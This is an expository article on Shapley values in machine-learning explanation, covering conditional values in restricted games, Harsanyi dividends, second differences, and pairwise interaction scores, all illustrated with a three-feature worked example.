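# Conditional Shapley values and the measurement of pairwise interaction between features

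## Features as players and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. It gives each player one number, their share of what the whole group produces. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the rule to explain predictions. They treat a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the group's product, so each input's Shapley value is its share of the prediction.

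Giving each input a single share can hide how inputs interact. Two inputs may matter only in combination, or either may make the other redundant, and their shares can be the same in both cases. Conditional Shapley values recover some of this information. An input's conditional Shapley value is its share when one chosen other input is left out of the game, and a difference between this share and the ordinary one is a sign that the two inputs affect each other's contribution.

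### From a prediction to a coalition game

A coalition game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of $N$. Game theorists call the subset a coalition and the number its worth. The empty coalition has worth zero.

A prediction becomes a game of this kind when we fix one input to the model and treat its features as the players. The worth $v(S)$ is then the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, minus its output when none are. The worth of the full set, $v(N)$, is the amount to be explained. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts €300,000 for a flat of 50 square metres on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The model's average prediction over all flats is €310,000, so the contributions of the four features must sum to −€10,000. One possible division assigns €30,000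 to the park, €10,000 to the floor area, nothing to the storey and −€50,000 to the cat ban.

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so each absent feature needs a substitute value, and every $v(S)$ depends on the choice of substitute. Molnar, for example, copies the missing values from another flat picked at random. The players need not be raw inputs. In *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, they are hidden nodes that represent genes in a neural network.

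The rest of the exposition needs an example small enough to work through by hand. Take a model with three features, each either 0 or 1:

$$f(x) = 10x_1 + 20x_2 + 20x_1x_2 + 10x_2x_3 + 10x_1x_2x_3$$

The input to explain has all three features at 1, and a 0 stands in for an absent feature. Writing $v(12)$ for $v(\{1,2\})$ and so on, the worths are:

| Coalition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
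| Worth $v$ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

In practice, an analyst cannot see the model's formula and can obtain only the seven worths, by switching features on and off.

### Marginal contributions and the Shapley formula

The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks $i$ is the worth $i$ adds by joining, $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$. In the example, feature 1 adds 10 when it joins either the empty coalition or feature 3 alone, 30 when it joins feature 2 alone (50 − 20), and 40 when it joins both (70 − 30). A single figure for feature 1's contribution therefore requires a rule for averaging these four values.

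Shapley's answer was to let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. As Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it, a player's value is the expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In symbols, with $P_i$ for the set of players who come before $i$ in a given order,

$$\phi_i(N) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P_i\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i)\big].$$

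Three players can arrive in six orders. For feature 1 they give:

| Order of arrival | Already present when 1 arrives | Feature 1 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | nobody | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | nobody | 10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 40 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 3 | 40 |

The last column sums to 140, and a sixth of that is 23.33. The same procedure gives feature 2 a value of 38.33 and feature 3 a value of 8.33. These are the unconditional Shapley values of the example, and they add up to 70.

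The table has some repetition in it, because feature 1's contribution depends on who is already present and not on the order in which they came. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use this to rewrite the sum over orders as a sum over subsets. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ ways and the remaining players can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, so

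$$\phi_i(N) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. Feature 1 gets 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 40/3, which is 23.33 again. Each coalition size from zero to $n-1$ has the same total weight, so coalitions of intermediate size each get less because there are more of them.

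The usual argument for this average over others rests on four axioms, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sets out as follows.

- **Efficiency:** the values of all players add up to $v(N)$.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
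- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of other games, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The first three are hard to dispute if the aim is a fair division. Linearity is more contentious, and Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists have regarded its additive part as a mathematical convenience. They also show that without linearity, a rule could give each dummy its own worth and split the rest evenly among the other players. In the running example, which has no dummies, that rule would give 23.33 to every feature, including feature 3, which achieves nothing alone. Linearity is also useful here because it lets an analyst break a game into simple parts and divide each part separately.

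### Second differences and dividends

The varying figures for feature 1 already contain the information about interaction. Feature 1 adds 10 to the empty coalition but 30 to feature 2, so the presence of feature 2 raises its contribution by 20. The general form of this comparison is the second difference,

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S),$$

where $S$ contains neither $i$ nor $j$. It is the marginal contribution of $i$ with $j$ present, less the marginal contribution of $i$ with $j$ absent. Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes nothing, so feature 2 gains exactly as much from feature 1 as feature 1 gains from feature 2. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, speak of a positive interaction in the presence of $S$ when the second difference is above zero, and of a negative one when it is below.

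The interaction between two features can depend on the set $S$ of other features present. In the example, $\Delta_{12}(\emptyset)$ is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, but $\Delta_{12}(\{3\})$ is 70 − 10 − 30 + 0 = 30. Features 1 and 3 do not interact when feature 2 is absent, but they have a second difference of 10 when it is present.

In a market that Shapley analysed in 1967, the second difference depends more drastically on which other players are present. Each trader owns one left or one right glove. A complete pair is worth a dollar, and unmatched gloves are worth nothing. Suppose the market has one left glove and two right ones. Without the left glove, the right gloves are worthless, separately or together, so their second difference is zero. With the left glove present, either right glove completes the pair and the other adds nothing. All three gloves are worth 1, the left glove with either right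 one is worth 1, and the left glove alone is worth 0, so the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The Shapley values are 0.667 for the owner of the left glove and 0.167 for each of the others.

A pair of players in a game of $n$ has $2^{n-2}$ second differences, one for each coalition of the others. Many of them overlap in content, and it helps to have a set of quantities that do not. These are the dividends, which go back to the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend $a(T)$ is the part of the worth that appears only when all members of $T$ are present, after subtracting everything that smaller groups within $T$ already produce:

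$$a(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

For a single player the dividend is the player's worth. For a pair it is $v(ij) - v(i) - v(j)$, the second difference at the empty coalition. For the three features of the example it is 70 − 50 − 10 − 30 + 10 + 20 + 0 = 10. The non-zero dividends are $a(1)=10$, $a(2)=20$, $a(12)=20$, $a(23)=10$ and $a(123)=10$, which are the coefficients in the formula for $f$. The seven worths are therefore enough to reconstruct how this model combines its features, without looking inside it.

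Adding up the dividends of all groups inside a coalition gives back the coalition's worth. For features 1 and 2 together that is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50. Second differences are sums of dividends too. According to a lemma in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021),

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} a(T\cup\{i,j\}),$$

which accounts for the figures above: features 1 and 2 have a second difference of 20 when feature 3 is absent, and the three-way dividend of 10 joins it when feature 3 is present.

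The Shapley value has an especially simple form in these terms. Each dividend goes in equal parts to the members of the group that produces it, a result that *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) traces to Harsanyi's work of 1963:

$$\phi_i(N) = \sum_{T\ni i} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

The equal split follows from the random order of arrival. The dividend of $T$ is added when the last member of $T$ arrives, and that member receives all of it. Every member is equally likely to be last, so each receives $a(T)/|T|$ on average. The axioms give the same result. In a game whose only nonzero dividend is $a(T)$, players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing, the members of $T$ are interchangeable and get equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts sum to $a(T)$. By linearity, each player's shares can then be added up over all groups $T$.

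For the running example:

$$\phi_1(N) = 10 + \tfrac{20}{2} + \tfrac{10}{3} = 23.33$$

$$\phi_2(N) = 20 + \tfrac{20}{2} + \tfrac{10}{2} + \tfrac{10}{3} = 38.33$$

$$\phi_3(N) = 0 + \tfrac{10}{2} + \tfrac{10}{3} = 8.33$$

More than half of feature 1's value, 13.33 out of 23.33, comes from dividends that it produces jointly with other features. All of feature 3's value comes from such joint dividends.

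### What the values leave out

Nobody could learn this from the three totals. Consider a second model, $g(x) = 23.33x_1 + 38.33x_2 + 8.33x_3$, at the same input. Here each feature adds the same amount whoever else is present. Every second difference is zero, the game is additive, and the Shapley values are 23.33, 38.33 and 8.33, exactly as before. (The decimals are rounded; the exact figures are 70/3, 115/3 and 25/3.)

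Removing feature 2 lowers the output above baseline from 70 to 31.67 in $g$ and from 70 to 10 in the original model. The drop is larger in the original model because the terms that feature 2 shares with features 1 and 3 also disappear. An analyst who had only the Shapley values could not tell which drop to expect.

The Shapley values also do not show whether an interaction is positive or negative. Suppose a third model has $a(1)=33.33$, $a(2)=48.33$, $a(3)=8.33$ and $a(12)=-20$. Features 1 and 2 now partly duplicate each other, so each is worth 20 less when the other is present. Sharing the negative dividend equally takes 10 from each, and the Shapley values are once again 23.33, 38.33 and 8.33. This loss of information is unavoidable because a game with three players has seven free numbers but only three Shapley values, and a game with ten players has 1,023 free numbers but only ten Shapley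 values.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley values retain almost no information. Their model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the expected product is zero, so only the full set has a non-zero worth and the only dividend belongs to all $d$ features jointly. Each feature therefore receives $1/d$ of the output, even if one has a far larger value than the rest. In a linear model with independent features, by contrast, a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is its coefficient times its distance from its average, so averaging these contributions loses no information.

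In 1999, long before the Shapley value became popular in machine learning, the game theorists Grabisch and Roubens observed in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* that a value measures a player's average added worth but does not explain why that worth is large, and "gives no information on the phenomena of interaction or cooperation". They proposed looking instead at the sign of the second difference, or at the average of that difference over all coalitions.

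### Two meanings of "conditional"

The term "conditional Shapley value" has two meanings. It can refer to a feature's value in a restricted game, in which one other feature is always absent and only the remaining $n-1$ features play. Tsai and colleagues use restricted games to state an axiom about interaction. In the machine-learning literature, the term is more likely to mean what it does for Olsen and colleagues, a Shapley value from a game in which all $n$ features play and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given that the features in $S$ have their actual values. In this second sense, "conditional" describes the probability distribution that fills in absent features.

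The two ideas are independent, and an analyst could combine them by restricting a game whose worths are conditional expectations. From here on, "conditional Shapley value" always means a value in a restricted game, and $\phi_i(-j)$ denotes the value of feature $i$ when feature $j$ is absent from every coalition. We call the game that Olsen and colleagues study "observational", which is the other name they record for it.

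## Computing one feature's value with another held fixed

To compute the conditional value $\phi_i(-j)$, discard every coalition that contains $j$, and average $i$'s marginal contributions to the remaining ones with the Shapley weights for $n-1$ players:

$$\phi_i(-j) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the three-feature example, removing feature 2 leaves the coalitions 1, 3 and 13, with worths 10, 0 and 10. Feature 1 adds 10 to the empty coalition and 10 to coalition 3. With two features left, each contribution has a weight of one half, so $\phi_1(-2)=10$. Removing feature 1 instead leaves the coalitions 2, 3 and 23, with worths 20, 0 and 30. Feature 2 adds 20 to the empty coalition and 30 to coalition 3, so $\phi_2(-1)=25$. The unconditional values of features 1 and 2 were 23.33 and 38.33.

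The restricted game has one fewer player, different weights and a different total to share, $v(N\setminus\{j\})$ instead of $v(N)$. The total is 70 for all three features, but only 10 for features 1 and 3 without feature 2. The model, the values of the other features and the worth of every coalition that excludes $j$ stay the same. An analyst who already has all the worths of the full game therefore doesn't need to run the model again.

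The conditional value of feature 2 is its average contribution over the orders in which feature 1 arrives last, so that no other feature's contribution depends on feature 1. Here that value is 25. Deleting the terms that involve feature 1 from the formula for $\phi_2(N)$ and scaling up the remaining weights to sum to one incorrectly gives 23.33. The weights of 1/3 and 1/6 become 2/3 and 1/3, which averages feature 2's contribution over all orders in which feature 1 arrives after feature 2, whether or not it arrives last.

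Biologists use the same quantity to analyse experiments. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced a method that applies the Shapley value to systems whose parts an experimenter can disable. The players are elements such as neurons or genes, and the worth of a coalition is the system's measured performance with the coalition's elements intact and the rest perturbed. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, restated the 2004 definition of element $i$'s value in "the subgame of all elements without element *j*", and explained it as the average marginal importance of $i$ when $j$ is perturbed. In the laboratory, this means disabling $j$ in every experiment while varying which of the other elements are intact.

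A feature has one conditional value for each other feature that might be missing, and these values can be higher or lower than its unconditional value. In the market with one left glove and two right ones, the owner of a right glove has an unconditional value of 0.167. This falls to 0 without the left glove, because nobody can complete a pair. It rises to 0.5 without the other right glove, because the two remaining traders need each other equally. Kaufman and colleagues call the first kind of dependence, in which $i$ contributes only if $j$ is intact, "epistatic", a term from genetics.

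### Keeping the other feature present

The counterpart of $\phi_i(-j)$ is feature $i$'s value when $j$ belongs to every coalition. Grabisch and Roubens define the game for this case, which they call the game "in the presence of" $j$. Its players are again the $n-1$ features other than $j$, and its worths are

$$v_{+j}(S) = v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(\{j\}).$$

The Shapley value of $i$ in this game is $\phi_i(+j)$. Written out, it has the same weights as $\phi_i(-j)$ and differs only in the marginal contributions:

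$$\phi_i(+j) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

The term $v(\{j\})$ is subtracted because a coalition game must give the empty coalition a worth of zero, and $j$ has already produced $v(\{j\})$ before any other feature joins. The subtraction cancels out of every marginal contribution, so it does not affect $\phi_i(+j)$, but without it the values would not add up to the worth of the full coalition. With feature 2 present, features 1 and 3 have values of 35 and 15, which sum to 50, the full 70 less the 20 that feature 2 produces on its own.

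The table gives the marginal contributions behind the four values for features 1 and 2. In each row, the two contributions have equal weight.

| Value | Feature 3 absent | Feature 3 present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1(-2)$ | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| $\phi_1(+2)$ | 50 − 20 = 30 | 70 − 30 = 40 | 35 |
| $\phi_2(-1)$ | 20 − 0 = 20 | 30 − 0 = 30 | 25 |
| $\phi_2(+1)$ | 50 − 10 = 40 | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 |

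Dividends make the difference between the two situations easier to see. If $j$ is absent, no group containing $j$ can form, and its dividend disappears. Feature $i$ keeps its usual share of the dividends that do not need $j$:

$$\phi_i(-j) = \sum_{T\ni i,\; j\notin T} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

If $j$ is always present, a group $T$ that contains $j$ produces its dividend as soon as its other members have arrived. Those $|T|-1$ members split the dividend among themselves, and $j$ takes no share:

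$$\phi_i(+j) = \phi_i(-j) + \sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}} \frac{a(T)}{|T|-1}.$$

For feature 1 with feature 2 present, this gives 10 + 20 + 10/2 = 35. Feature 1 receives all of the dividend it shares with feature 2 and half of the three-way dividend.

### Two features as one player

Grabisch and Roubens also use a game in which two players always act together, which they take from Nowak (1997). A single player $[ij]$ replaces $i$ and $j$. A coalition without $[ij]$ keeps its old worth, and when $[ij]$ joins a coalition $S$, the resulting coalition is worth $v(S\cup\{i,j\})$. Kaufman and colleagues define the same thing for biological systems and call it a compound element. *IBD*, a later method for detecting backdoors in neural networks, also treats two parts of an input as a unit and compares the unit's Shapley value with a separate value for each part.

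In the running example, the merged player [12] adds 50 to the empty coalition and 70 to feature 3, so its value is 60. This is also the sum of two conditional values. Adding features 1 and 2 to a coalition together has the same effect as adding feature 2 first and then feature 1. Feature 2 makes its contribution with feature 1 absent, worth 25 on average, and feature 1 then makes its own with feature 2 present, worth 35. The other sequence gives 10 + 50, which is again 60. In general,

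$$\phi_{[ij]} = \phi_j(-i) + \phi_i(+j) = \phi_i(-j) + \phi_j(+i).$$

The identity is exact because all the games involved have $n-1$ players and so use the same weights. Grabisch and Roubens derive it while showing that two of their axioms for an interaction index are equivalent.

The merged player's value generally differs from the sum of the two unconditional values, which is 61.67 here. After the merge, feature 3 is one of only two players, so it arrives last half the time instead of a third of the time. It therefore receives half of the three-way dividend, and its value rises from 8.33 to 10. Grabisch and Roubens note that the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally, gives a merged pair the sum of its members' values. However, the Banzhaf value is not efficient, meaning that the values of all players need not add up to $v(N)$.

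### How the unconditional value mixes the two

The unconditional value $\phi_i(N)$ need not lie halfway between $\phi_i(+j)$ and $\phi_i(-j)$, even though $j$ is equally likely to arrive before or after $i$. For features 1 and 2, the halfway point is 22.5, but the unconditional value is 23.33.

The six orders of arrival explain the gap. Feature 2 comes first in two of them, and feature 1 then adds 35 on average. Feature 2 comes last in two others, where feature 1 adds 10. In the remaining two, feature 2 is in the middle, and feature 1 adds 10 in one order and 40 in the other, an average of 25. The mean of 35, 10 and 25 is 23.33. The two conditional values cover only the orders in which feature 2 is first or last, so a plain average of them leaves out the middle position. With only two features, there is no middle position, and the plain average is correct.

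For any number of features, the unconditional value is a mixture whose proportions depend on how many features have arrived. Put everyone except $j$ in a random order, and let $S$ be the set of features ahead of $i$. Then insert $j$ at random into one of the $n$ available places, counting both ends of the line. Of these places, $|S|+1$ are ahead of $i$ and $n-1-|S|$ are behind it. With $p(S)$ for the weight that $S$ has in the formulas for $\phi_i(-j)$ and $\phi_i(+j)$,

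$$\phi_i(N) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} p(S)\Big[\tfrac{n-1-|S|}{n}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big) + \tfrac{|S|+1}{n}\big(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big)\Big].$$

The contributions made with $j$ present have half of the total weight, but more of that half goes to large coalitions than to small ones, because $j$ is more likely to have arrived before $i$ when many features have. By contrast, a given $S$ has the same weight in $\phi_i(+j)$ as in $\phi_i(-j)$.

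Subtracting the plain average from this expression gives the size of the error in terms of second differences:

$$\phi_i(N) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\phi_i(+j)+\phi_i(-j)\big] = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} p(S)\,\frac{2|S|+2-n}{2n}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The fractions are negative for small coalitions and positive for large ones, and their weighted sum is zero, so the error is zero if the second difference is the same for every $S$. The plain average can therefore be wrong only when other features change the interaction between $i$ and $j$. In the example, feature 3 raises the second difference from 20 to 30, which gives an error of 30/12 − 20/12 = 0.83.

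### Recovering the unconditional value

Although two conditional values are not enough to recover $\phi_i(N)$, a complete set of the values $\phi_i(-j)$, one for each other feature, comes close. The only further information needed is what $i$ adds when everyone else is present:

$$n\,\phi_i(N) = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) + \sum_{j\neq i}\phi_i(-j).$$

The formula follows from considering which player arrives last. Each of the $n$ players is last with probability $1/n$. If $i$ is last, it contributes $v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$. If some other player $j$ is last, the others arrive in random order without $j$, so $i$'s expected contribution is $\phi_i(-j)$. Averaging over the $n$ possibilities and multiplying by $n$ gives the formula.

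Feature 1 contributes 70 − 30 = 40 when it arrives last. Its conditional values are 10 without feature 2 and 20 without feature 3. The 20 is the average of the 10 that feature 1 adds alone and the 30 it adds to feature 2. These three numbers total 70, and a third of that is 23.33. The same reasoning works if we consider which feature arrives first instead of last. If $i$ arrives first, it contributes $v(\{i\})$, and if $j$ arrives first, $i$'s expected contribution is $\phi_i(+j)$. For feature 1, the total is again 10 + 35 + 25 = 70.

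Game theorists disagree over whom to credit for the recursion. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, attribute it to Maschler and Owen (1989), in *The Consistent Shapley Value for Hyperplane Games*. Dragan (2014), in *Some Recursive Definitions for Linear Values of Cooperative TU Games*, credits Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*. Maschler and Owen published first. They use the argument about the last player to prove the formula for a wider class of games, which includes ordinary coalition games as a special case and allows the rates at which players can trade payoffs to vary from one coalition to another.

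The recursion also follows from an idea that Mas-Colell and Hart (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, published in May of the same year. They assign to each game a single number, the potential $P$, in such a way that the players' marginal contributions to the potential add up to the worth of the full coalition. With $P(\emptyset)=0$, this requirement fixes the potential of every restricted game in turn:

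$$P(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\Big[v(S) + \sum_{k\in S}P(S\setminus\{k\})\Big].$$

Mas-Colell and Hart proved that only one such function exists and that each player's marginal contribution to it, $P(N)-P(N\setminus\{i\})$, is that player's Shapley value. In the example, the potentials of single features are their worths, 10, 20 and 0. The pairs 12, 13 and 23 have potentials of 40, 10 and 25, and the full set has a potential of (70 + 40 + 10 + 25)/3 = 48.33. Feature 1's Shapley value is therefore 48.33 − 25 = 23.33.

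The same list of potentials contains every conditional value, because the result holds in restricted games too:

$$\phi_i(-j) = P(N\setminus\{j\}) - P(N\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

For feature 1 without feature 2, this is 10 − 0. Dragan derives the recursion from the potential by writing the defining equation for $N$ and for $N\setminus\{i\}$, and subtracting the second from the first. The differences between potentials on the right are the conditional values $\phi_i(-j)$, and those on the left combine into $n\,\phi_i(N)$.

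Potentials also show that two features always affect each other's value equally. The change in $i$'s value when $j$ leaves is

$$\phi_i(N)-\phi_i(-j) = P(N) - P(N\setminus\{i\}) - P(N\setminus\{j\}) + P(N\setminus\{i,j\}),$$

and exchanging $i$ and $j$ leaves the right-hand side as it was. Feature 1 loses 13.33 when feature 2 leaves, and feature 2 loses 13.33 when feature 1 leaves, even though their values are different. As Béal and colleagues recount, Roger Myerson made this property an axiom in 1980, under the name of balanced contributions, and showed that together with efficiency it singles out the Shapley value.

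To compute Shapley values, the recursion starts with single players and builds up to the full set. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) describes an algorithm of this kind for games in which a coalition is worth nothing until its members' combined weight passes a threshold. Any restricted game that stays below the threshold has Shapley values of zero, so the algorithm can fill them in immediately. A general model has no such shortcut, so the recursion needs the worth of every coalition, as the original formula does.

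### What it means to remove a feature

When a feature is absent from a coalition, the model still uses a substitute value for it, called its baseline. To compute $\phi_i(-j)$, an analyst keeps $j$ at its baseline in every coalition.

If the baseline is a single fixed input, ordinary software for Shapley values can therefore compute both kinds of conditional value. *Shapley Value Sampling*, a routine in the model-explanation library Captum, takes a function that runs the model, the input to explain and the baselines. To estimate $\phi_i(-j)$, the analyst sets $j$ to its baseline value in the input. Switching $j$ on or off then doesn't change the output, so $j$ becomes a dummy. To estimate $\phi_i(+j)$, the analyst keeps the original input and sets the baseline of $j$ to its actual value. This makes $j$ present in every run, including the one that defines the starting point, so the software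 subtracts $v(\{j\})$ automatically.

The first procedure is valid because the Shapley values of the other players do not change when a dummy leaves the game. Béal and colleagues list this property as an axiom, "dummy player out". They also consider a player that loses all its synergies but keeps the worth it has alone, so that it adds the same amount to every coalition. Such a player is also a dummy, so the others receive the same values as if it had left. $\phi_i(-j)$ is therefore the same whether $j$ leaves the game or only stops interacting. In the running example, feature 1's value falls to 10 even if feature 2 still adds its own 20 to every coalition.

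The reduced game that Mas-Colell and Hart use also removes a player, but it is useless for detecting interaction. (Grabisch and Roubens use the name "reduced game" for the one with a merged player.) Each coalition's value in this game is its value with the removed player included, minus that player's Shapley value in the game among them. Suppose feature 2 is removed. Features 1 and 2 together have a value of 50, and feature 2's Shapley value in the game between those two is 30, so feature 1 alone has a value of 20 in the reduced game. Feature 3 alone has 30 − 25 = 5, and features 1 and 3 together have 70 − 38.33 = 31.67. The Shapley values of the reduced game are 23.33 for feature 1 and 8.33 for feature 3, exactly as in the full game. According to Maschler and Owen, Mas-Colell and Hart proved that the remaining players' values always stay the same, so comparing them before and after the removal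 would show no change in any model, however strongly its features interact.

A developer could also remove $j$ more thoroughly, by training a new model without it, but feature $i$'s Shapley value in the new model can be very different from $\phi_i(-j)$. Suppose features 1 and 2 are equal in every training example, the trained model is $f(x)=10x_1$, and the input to explain has both features at 1 with a baseline of 0. The model ignores feature 2, so feature 2's Shapley value is 0, whether or not feature 1 is held at its baseline. A model trained without feature 1 could learn $10x_2$ instead, which would give feature 2 a Shapley value of 10.

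The increase from 0 to 10 comes from the correlation in the training data, since the original model contains no interaction between the two features. Retraining is a good way to test whether one feature could replace another as a source of information. To find out how an existing model combines its features, the analyst has to keep the model fixed, although this can mean running it on inputs unlike any in its training data, such as one with feature 1 at 0 and feature 2 at 1.

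## Turning the comparison into an interaction score

Feature $i$ has three Shapley values that bear on its relation to feature $j$: $\phi_i(-j)$ when $j$ is absent throughout, $\phi_i(+j)$ when $j$ is present throughout, and $\phi_i(N)$ when $j$ is an ordinary player. For feature 1 in the running example, with feature 2 as the partner, they are 10, 35 and 23.33. Subtracting these values from one another gives three possible interaction scores:

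$$I_{ij}=\phi_i(+j)-\phi_i(-j),\qquad L_{ij}=\phi_i(N)-\phi_i(-j),\qquad G_{ij}=\phi_i(+j)-\phi_i(N).$$

The removal loss $L_{ij}$ is what $i$ loses when $j$ leaves the game, and the presence gain $G_{ij}$ is what $i$ gains when $j$ becomes a permanent member of every coalition. Their sum is the Shapley interaction index $I_{ij}$. For features 1 and 2, the index is 13.33 + 11.67 = 25.

All three scores are weighted sums of the same second differences, so they are all zero if the two features never interact. The scores differ in how they weight small and large coalitions, and in some games this gives them opposite signs.

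### Three ways to weight the second differences

The index is the easiest to break down, because $\phi_i(+j)$ and $\phi_i(-j)$ give each coalition $S$ the same weight. Subtracting one from the other, coalition by coalition, leaves the second difference:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{s!\,(n-s-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),\qquad s=|S|.$$

The removal loss is the average fall in feature $i$'s contribution when feature $j$ is removed, taken over all orders in which the $n$ features can arrive. If $j$ arrives after $i$, as it does in half the orders, the fall is zero. If $j$ arrives before $i$, the contribution falls by $\Delta_{ij}(S)$, where $S$ is the set of other features that arrive before $i$. With three features, feature 2 arrives before feature 1 in three of the six orders, (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1), where the second differences are 20, 30 and 30. The loss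 is therefore $80/6 \approx 13.33$.

To compute the presence gain, we move $j$ to the front of each order instead of removing it. This changes $i$'s contribution only if $j$ came after $i$. In the orders (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2), feature 1's contribution rises by 20, 20 and 30, so the average gain over all six orders is 11.67.

When $s$ other features are ahead of $i$, the chance that $j$ is ahead as well is $(s+1)/n$. Multiplying each weight in the index by this chance gives the loss, and multiplying it by the chance that $j$ is behind gives the gain:

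$$L_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{(s+1)!\,(n-s-2)!}{n!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The three pairs in the running example have these scores:

| Pair | $\Delta_{ij}$, third feature absent | $\Delta_{ij}$, third feature present | $I_{ij}$ | $L_{ij}$ | $G_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 13.33 | 11.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
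| 2 and 3 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 8.33 | 6.67 |

The weights sum to 1 in the index and to 1/2 in each of the other two scores. In the index, every coalition size has the same total weight, $1/(n-1)$. In the removal loss, the total for size $s$ is $(s+1)/(n(n-1))$, which increases with $s$. With ten features, the second difference with all eight other features present has nine times the weight of the second difference at the empty coalition. In the presence gain, that ratio is reversed.

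This matters in the glove market, where the two right gloves have a second difference of zero without the left glove and −1 with it, so they compete only in the larger coalition. Their index is −0.5, their removal loss is −0.333 and their presence gain is −0.167. The negative loss means that the owner of one right glove is better off when the owner of the other leaves.

In terms of dividends, each score is a sum over the groups $T$ that contain both features, with $t=|T|$:

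$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{a(T)}{t-1},\qquad L_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{a(T)}{t},\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{a(T)}{t(t-1)}.$$

The removal loss is $i$'s equal share of the dividend of every group that includes both $i$ and $j$. For features 1 and 2 it is 20/2 + 10/3. If no group larger than a pair has a dividend, the loss and the gain are each half the index. They differ when larger groups have dividends, because the gain includes only a tiny share of a large group's dividend. The dividend of a ten-feature group contributes a ninth of its size to the index, a tenth to the loss and a ninetieth to the gain.

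### Checking the scores against known totals

Adding up one feature's scores over all its partners gives a total that an analyst can also work out separately:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}I_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(\{i\}),$$

$$\sum_{j\neq i}L_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-\phi_i(N),$$

$$\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}=\phi_i(N)-v(\{i\}).$$

The first total follows from the dividends. In a group $T$ of $t$ features that includes $i$, feature $i$ has $t-1$ partners. Each partner's score contains $a(T)/(t-1)$, so summing over the partners gives the whole dividend $a(T)$. The other two totals come from rearranging the recursions that build $\phi_i(N)$ from $\phi_i(-j)$ and $\phi_i(+j)$.

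Feature 1 adds 10 when it arrives first and 40 when it arrives last, and its Shapley value is 23.33. Its scores must therefore add up to 40 − 10 = 30 for the index, 40 − 23.33 = 16.67 for the loss and 23.33 − 10 = 13.33 for the gain, and they do, apart from rounding.

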